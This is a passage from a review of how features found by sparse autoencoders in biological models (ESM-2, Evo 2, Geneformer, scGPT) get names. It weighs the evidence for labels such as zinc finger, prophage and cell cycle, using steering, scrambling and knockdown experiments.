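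The new labels should come from experiments or measured structures, because an automatic label may be based on the same sequence similarity that activated the feature, or even on a prediction from ESM-2.

Researchers can also do this without waiting, by naming the features with a database release from several years ago and checking which false alarms have since gained labels. ESM-2 suits this test because it trained on sequences without annotations and can't have memorised the newer labels. Claude's descriptions would need more care, since Claude may have read about the newer findings.

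In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, Lindsey shows how much the choice of database can matter. She and her colleagues searched databases much larger than the original reference database for about 600 proteins of unknown function from viruses that infect bacteria. They found a near-identical match for 94%, but 82% of those matches had no known function either. Only about 10% had a specific function that the original reference had missed. In 55% of those cases, the matching entry was newer than the reference.

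The study used ESM-2's activations as a whole and did not name single features, but its results are a good reason not to read an unlabelled activation as new biology. About 90 proteins had activations unlike those of any known protein, and 32 had no relative in the sequence databases, but only seven were in both groups. None of the 32 had a new fold.

### Steering proteins

Simon and Zou also steered some features to see what they do. Three features activate on the regularly spaced glycines of collagen, and three others on glycine in general. In a short sequence with one glycine and a gap three places later, they raised the features' activations at the glycine only. The general features made glycine more likely only at that position, while the collagen features also made it more likely in the gap. This supports naming the collagen features "glycine at every third position" rather than "glycine",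 a difference that activations at a single position could not have shown.

The PREreview reviewers found the example too simple and asked how steering would work for something like an enzyme family, where the right answer isn't one amino acid at a fixed distance.

Villegas Garcia and Ansuini tried a harder target, the zinc finger, which is a small structure held together by a zinc atom. They started from random sequences, then raised the activation of one or two features and sampled new amino acids from the model's predictions, repeating these two steps 100 times. They made 180 sequences per condition, varying the sequence length and steering strength, and searched them for known zinc-finger patterns.

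| Features raised | Zinc-finger matches in 180 sequences |
|---|---|
| Two features linked to zinc fingers | 24 |
| The stronger of the two alone | 3 |
| None, one random feature or two random features | 0 |

The two features together clearly push the model towards something like a zinc finger. But many zinc fingers have two cysteines and two histidines at roughly fixed distances, so a feature that only promoted those two amino acids would also produce matches. Suppose steering made a fifth of the sequence cysteine and another fifth histidine, in random order. If the pattern allows three spacings within each pair and has 12 amino acids between the pairs, it would appear in about 10% of sequences of 30 amino acids, compared with the 13% (24 matches) observed.

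Shuffling each generated sequence and searching again would show whether the order of the amino acids matters. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini have some evidence that it does. When they predicted the shapes of some of the sequences, they tended to find a pair of strands beside a helix, as in a typical zinc finger.

Parsan and colleagues lowered a feature that correlates with hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, while ESMFold predicted the shape of myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The surface that water can reach grew by 31.5%, which fits the feature's name because hydrophobic amino acids tend to sit inside a protein. The surface also grew when ESMFold received the correct sequence and only the activations changed. The result is for one protein, and they say that a simpler method, such as a classifier trained to detect hydrophobicity, might do the same.

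*Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports that fixing or ablating annotated features raised the predicted activity of enzymes. A computer scored the result in all of these experiments. No study in this group has shown in a laboratory that a protein steered towards a named function performs it.

### Starting from the name

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, reverse the order. They choose the concepts first and train one feature for each, alongside ordinary features that are free to learn anything. For concept $i$, a small classifier reads the layer's activations $x$ and estimates the probability that the concept is present:

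$$p_i = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

Here $b$ is the SAE's offset, and training on annotated proteins sets $w_i$ and $c_i$. The feature uses a rescaled version of the same direction $w_i$. When $p_i$ is above 0.5, ProtSAE also raises the feature's activation to at least the average of the ordinary features, so that it helps rebuild $x$. Further training terms encode known relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another.

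This removes the search through millions of pairs, because each concept has only one candidate feature. The table compares how well ProtSAE, an ordinary SAE, and a plain classifier on ESM-2's activations predict protein functions. $F_{\max}$ is an F1-style score at its best threshold.

| Method | $F_{\max}$ | AUPRC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Plain classifier | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
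| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

ProtSAE does about as well as the plain classifier, as expected, since it contains one. The scores show that ESM-2's activations hold information about these functions. They are much weaker evidence that ESM-2 represents each function along its own direction, because the labels helped to choose the direction.

Two of Liu and colleagues' observations suggest that it often doesn't. Without the forced activation, the SAE tended to rebuild $x$ from its ordinary features and use the named ones less. When the researchers let the rebuilding error adjust the directions $w_i$ as well, rebuilding improved slightly but the AUC dropped sharply. The directions that best describe ESM-2's activations apparently differ from those that best predict the labels.

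A trained feature can also learn a correlate of its concept. Liu and colleagues show a feature for "iron ion binding" that activates strongly across a TonB-dependent receptor, the same kind of channel as in the TBDR example. This receptor carries iron into bacteria, so the activation is plausible. However, the function labels apply to whole proteins and don't mark where the iron binds, so the feature could have learned to recognise the channel instead. Some of these channels carry vitamin B12. If the feature is just as active on those, "TonB-dependent receptor" is the better name. Testing the feature on iron-binding proteins that look nothing like a channel would also help.

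In InterPLM, an unlabelled Nudix box lowers a feature's score but doesn't change the feature itself. ProtSAE, however, uses annotations during training, so each unlabelled example trains the feature to stay inactive on proteins of that kind, which makes it less useful for finding gaps in the database.

Steering results are still encouraging. Liu and colleagues hid half of the amino acids in seven proteins and had the model fill them in with and without the relevant feature raised. The predicted shapes of the steered versions were closer to those of natural proteins with the chosen function.

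### When a mutation silences a feature

The PREreview reviewers also asked how features respond to changes in the sequence. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) partly answers this question. It trained SAEs on the activations for normal proteins and used annotations to give their features names such as "kinase domain" and "ATP binding site". The test data came from deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes thousands of variants of a protein, most with a single changed amino acid, and measures how well each one works.

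A mutation can lower a feature's activation at many positions besides the mutated one. Mutations that silenced a named feature at more positions were also the ones after which the protein had lost more function in laboratory measurements, which the SAEs had no access to. In five datasets on kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules, the silencing was concentrated in subdomain IX, where damage is known to impair the enzyme.

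This is the strongest link so far between named features and experiments. It counts against the simplest version of the family explanation, because a feature that responded only to the family should stay active when one amino acid changes and the protein still belongs to that family. But a damaging mutation also makes a sequence less likely under ESM-2, which might lower many features at once. If unnamed features, or features named for something unrelated, predicted the damage equally well, the result would be weak evidence for the name "ATP binding site". A more specific test would compare mutations that stop a kinase from binding ATP but leave it properly folded with mutations that damage it elsewhere. A correctly named feature should respond mainly to the first group.

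## Names in DNA and single-cell models

A biologist can point to a zinc-binding site in a protein's sequence, but some names refer to things that no single input contains. A *prophage* is the DNA of a virus that infected a bacterium and stayed in its genome, so the word describes where the DNA came from. A biological pathway is a process in which genes and proteins affect one another over time, whereas a single-cell measurement captures only one moment.

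### The prophage feature in Evo 2

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, reads DNA one base at a time and predicts the next base. It was trained on the genomes of bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, without labels marking prophages. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 26 of the version with 7 billion parameters.

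To find a prophage feature, they started from the concept. They took sequences of 100,000 bases from 100 bacterial genomes, each centred on a region that the program geNomad had marked as viral. For each feature $f$, they compared the average activation inside and outside the viral regions:

$$d_f = \bar{a}_f(\text{viral}) - \bar{a}_f(\text{bacterial})$$

The blog post *Contrastive feature search* explains why it helps to subtract a feature's average activation outside the viral regions from its average inside them. A feature that averages 2.0 inside and 1.9 outside is probably active on most bacterial DNA, and its difference is only 0.1. A feature that averages 0.8 inside and 0.1 outside ranks higher because its difference is 0.7. Feature f/19746 had the largest difference.

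Feature f/19746 was also more active in the viral regions than in bacterial stretches of the same length. That comparison apparently used the same 100 genomes that were used to select the feature, so it is weak evidence about new genomes. But the feature also activates on *E. coli* prophages annotated in RefSeq, a separate database.

At best, the feature responds to signs of viral origin, not to the origin itself, because two identical sequences would activate it equally whatever their histories. It could also respond to an unusual mix of bases, genes typical of viruses, or particular viral sequences that Evo 2 memorised during training.

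### Altering a CRISPR array

Bacteria keep short fragments of viral DNA, called spacers, which help them recognise the same virus later. In a CRISPR array, the spacers alternate with copies of a repeated sequence. Feature f/19746 activates on the spacers of an array in *E. coli*, which seems to support the name "viral origin".

Brixi and colleagues then altered the array in three ways:

1. They scrambled every spacer and left the repeats alone. The activation pattern stayed the same.
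2. They kept the spacers and replaced all the repeats with copies of one scrambled sequence. The feature no longer activated on the first two spacers.
3. They kept the spacers and replaced each repeat with a different scrambled sequence. The pattern disappeared.

The first and third results are enough to test the rival names:

| Name | Spacers scrambled | Spacers intact, repeats all different |
|---|---|---|
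| "Viral origin" | Inactive | Active |
| "Memorised viral sequence" | Inactive | Active |
| "Unusual mix of bases" | Active | Active |
| "Typical viral genes" | Inactive | Inactive |
| Observed | Active | Inactive |

The third row assumes that scrambling only reorders the bases. The fourth row follows because a spacer is about 30 bases long, too short to hold a typical gene.

None of the four names fits both results. In this array, the feature responds to the position after a repeat, whatever DNA is there. It is active even after the last repeat, where no spacer follows. The second result also fits a response to position, because Evo 2 processes DNA in one direction, so an unfamiliar sequence would have to appear more than once before the model could treat it as a repeat.

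Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phage DNA and has not simply memorised phage sequences. "Viral DNA expected here" would then be a better name than "viral DNA", at least in the array. That name would also suit a model that predicts what comes next, much as GraphCast's cyclone features match a storm's position six hours later. But the feature may instead have two unrelated meanings, one for prophages and one for CRISPR arrays. If a researcher used steering to raise f/19746 in ordinary bacterial DNA and Evo 2 began to write phage genes, that would support the "viral DNA expected here" reading.

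The evidence is thin because it comes from one array in one strain. The experiment also doesn't show which of the three names best fits the feature's response to prophages themselves, which the researchers did not alter. Shuffling a prophage's bases would preserve its mix of bases but destroy its genes and any memorised sequence. Rewriting its genes with different codons (three-base units) for the same amino acids would keep the proteins the same but disrupt a memorised sequence. If the feature stayed active after the rewriting but not after the shuffling, "typical viral genes" would be the best of the three names. The SAE is public, as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, so anyone with enough computing power can run these tests.

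### The same feature on 80 other genomes

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested feature f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 prophages from published, expert-annotated collections. The feature activated cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy everywhere or activated in a few places unrelated to prophages.

They smoothed the signal and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no lists.

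| Method | MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad | 0.794 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

For a single feature, 0.636 is a good score, and it shows that the name applies well beyond *E. coli*. The classifier's small lead suggests that Evo 2 holds some information about prophages that this feature doesn't capture. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the signal may be spread over several features, or that Evo 2 was trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria.

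Shuffling the bases in short DNA fragments tests how much the mix of bases helps classifiers based on Evo 2. These classifiers scored between 0.01 and 0.12 on the shuffled DNA, compared with at least 0.94 on intact DNA, so the mix of bases explains little of what they do. It probably explains little of feature f/19746's activity too, but that feature wasn't tested this way.

The label "mobile DNA" is harder to rule out. Bacterial genomes contain other elements that move between cells, and some share genes with prophages. Brixi and colleagues looked at the three places outside geNomad's viral regions where f/19746 was most active and found genes that fit either label, such as integrases, which insert DNA into a genome. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed 305 unannotated regions that their classifiers had flagged, and judged only 22 to be "likely phage" and another 47 to be genomic islands or similar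 mobile elements. Measuring f/19746's activity on mobile elements that contain no viral genes would show whether "prophage" is too narrow.

### How a feature gets a pathway name

Geneformer and scGPT are models of gene activity in single cells. Geneformer receives a list of a cell's genes ranked by relative activity, while scGPT receives the activity levels themselves. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* describes Geneformer's training as recovering missing or corrupted genes. An SAE feature in either model has one activation for each gene in each cell.

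*Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (2025) was an early search for concepts in such models. The fullest account of their SAE features comes from Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, which covers every layer of both models. It names features by *enrichment*. For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and checked whether they overlapped a curated gene set more than chance would allow. If $N$ genes could have been chosen, $K$ of them belong to the set, and $n$ top genes include $x$ from the set, the probability of an overlap at least this large is

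$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i=x}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 genes belong to a "cell division" set. Twenty genes drawn at random would include 0.2 from the set on average, and the probability of drawing four or more is about 0.00004. A feature whose top 20 genes include four from the set would therefore probably be named "cell division", even after a correction for the many comparisons.

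The result depends heavily on which genes count as possible choices. If the cells use only 2,000 genes, including all 100 in the set, the probability of four matches is about 0.015, which might not be significant after the correction.

A tiny probability in an enrichment test shows that the overlap is unlikely to be luck, but the name can still fit poorly. In the example, only four of the 20 top genes are in the set, a precision of 0.20, and the set has 100 genes, so the recall is 0.04. The F1 score is about 0.07, far below the 0.5 that InterPLM required for protein features.

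This method gave at least one name to 52.4% of Geneformer's 82,525 active features and 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. The named Geneformer features matched nearly eight terms each on average, so giving a feature a single name usually means choosing among several. Kendiukhov doesn't report an untrained-model control, so it's unclear how many of these names depend on training.

The names are also based on genes rather than cells. Feature F3717, in Geneformer's first layer, was named "cell cycle" because its top genes include CDK1 and CDC20. It might be active on these genes only when a cell is dividing, or whenever they appear in a cell's gene list. In the second case, "cell-cycle genes" would be a fair name, but the feature wouldn't show that a cell is dividing. Comparing the feature's activity on these genes in dividing and resting cells would show which case is true.

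### Genes that rise and fall together

Naming a feature after a pathway can also lead readers to think the model has learned which genes control which. Suppose regulator R switches on genes A, B and C when a cell divides, and a different regulator switches on D and E at the same time.

| Cell | A, B and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Resting | Off | Off |
| Dividing | On | On |
| Dividing, with R disabled | Off | On |

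Data from ordinary cells cover only the first two rows, in which all five genes rise and fall together. A model trained to fill in missing genes can use A to predict D without any information about R. A feature active on all five genes would match a "cell division" set very well. But anyone who interpreted it as "genes that R switches on" would wrongly expect D and E to switch off when R is disabled.

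Shared activity can also result from common signals outside the cell or from mixtures of cell types, as Kendiukhov (2026) notes in *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues*.

Ablation gives some evidence that Geneformer uses its named features. Kendiukhov ablated 50 of them, one at a time, and compared the change in the model's output for genes in the named set with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and six features had ratios above 10. Part of this difference is built into the test, because a feature is named after the genes where it is most active, and ablating it has the most effect at those genes. A stricter test would compare the named genes with other genes on which the feature is equally active.

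Two of the features had the same name, "mitotic spindle microtubules", but ablating one lowered the model's output for the named genes and ablating the other raised it.

In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, which means there was no preference for the named genes. Kendiukhov had to give every gene the same activity level in that test because the original levels had not been saved, so the result is weak evidence about scGPT.

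### Switching genes off

The third row of the table requires an experiment. Kendiukhov used published data on leukaemia cells in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time, and compared Geneformer's features in these cells with those in untreated ones. The test covered 100 genes, 48 of which encode transcription factors, proteins that control other genes. If a feature encodes which genes a transcription factor controls, turning that factor down should change the feature, and the feature's top genes should include the factor's known targets.

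Turning a gene down changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors, or 6.2%, short of Kendiukhov's goal of 30%. New SAEs trained on a wider range of tissues raised the count to 5, but none of those 5 were among the original 3, so the increase looks more like chance than improvement.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer, not in the SAEs. The results clearly do not support reading these pathway names as claims about regulation. They are weaker evidence that Geneformer lacks this information, because the test used only 20 cells per gene and the database of known targets is incomplete. Running the same overlap test directly on the genes whose measured activity changed would help. If those genes also matched the known targets for only a few factors, we could hardly expect better results from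 the features.

In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026), Kendiukhov ablated features and recorded which features in later layers changed. When the ablated features were chosen for their strong names, the ablated and changed features shared a term in 51% to 69% of the links. When they were drawn at random from the features with names, the share was 22% to 26%, still at least 2.5 times the chance rate. Studying only the best-named features therefore greatly overstates how often linked features share a term.

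The links barely predicted whether turning down one gene would raise or lower another. Their accuracy was 0.03 percentage points above the baseline in the leukaemia cells and 0.35 points above it in a second cell line. But pairs in which a transcription factor physically binds near its target gene were about twice as common among the links as expected.

Kendiukhov got a partly opposing result in the study of residual-stream geometry, which used the similarity between two genes' activations, without SAEs, to predict whether one regulates the other. In kidney cells, this raised the AUC from 0.505 to 0.627. The models may therefore hold some information about regulation that named features don't capture. But the gain almost vanished for pairs in which both the regulator and the target were new to the classifier, so it may depend on the classifier having been trained on those particular genes.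 All three studies have the same sole author, so independent tests would add a lot.

### A name as a hypothesis

A feature's name can help biologists choose which genes to test before anyone has confirmed that the name is accurate. Suppose 1 in 50 unstudied genes belongs to a pathway, but the rate is 1 in 10 among those that activate a feature named after the pathway. A biologist who tests 20 genes that activate the feature would expect to find two members of the pathway, compared with 0.4 if the 20 were picked at random from all unstudied genes. The feature would be worth using even if it encoded nothing about how the pathway works.

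In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, Geneformer's developer describes predictions that experiments in cells later confirmed, including a new transcription factor in heart muscle cells. These were predictions made by the whole model, not names for its features, so they support the general argument more than any particular name.

The defence works only if the wording makes clear that the label is a hypothesis. Brixi and colleagues write that f/19746 is "closely associated with prophage regions", which their data support. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, a post by the company that helped build the SAE, has the caption "Evo 2 learned to identify prophage sequences", which does not allow for "mobile DNA" or for the scrambled spacers. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) uses the same SAE but words its claims more carefully. It chose and displayed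 its features on the same data, and calls the results "descriptive candidate associations rather than independently validated features".

For the features in this section, the wording could follow the evidence like this:

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Top genes overlap a curated set | "Top genes enriched for cell-cycle genes" |
| Largest difference in one collection of genomes | "Candidate prophage feature" |
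| Agreement with expert labels on other genomes | "Tracks annotated prophages, with an MCC of 0.64 on 80 genomes" |
| Correct predictions of which genes change when a regulator is turned down | "Tracks the targets of this regulator" |

Names for whole models need the same caution. In the post *Sparse autoencoders for single cell models*, Kendiukhov objects that people call these models "virtual cells" as if someone had tested the label, but also argues that they are, in a meaningful sense, models of cells.
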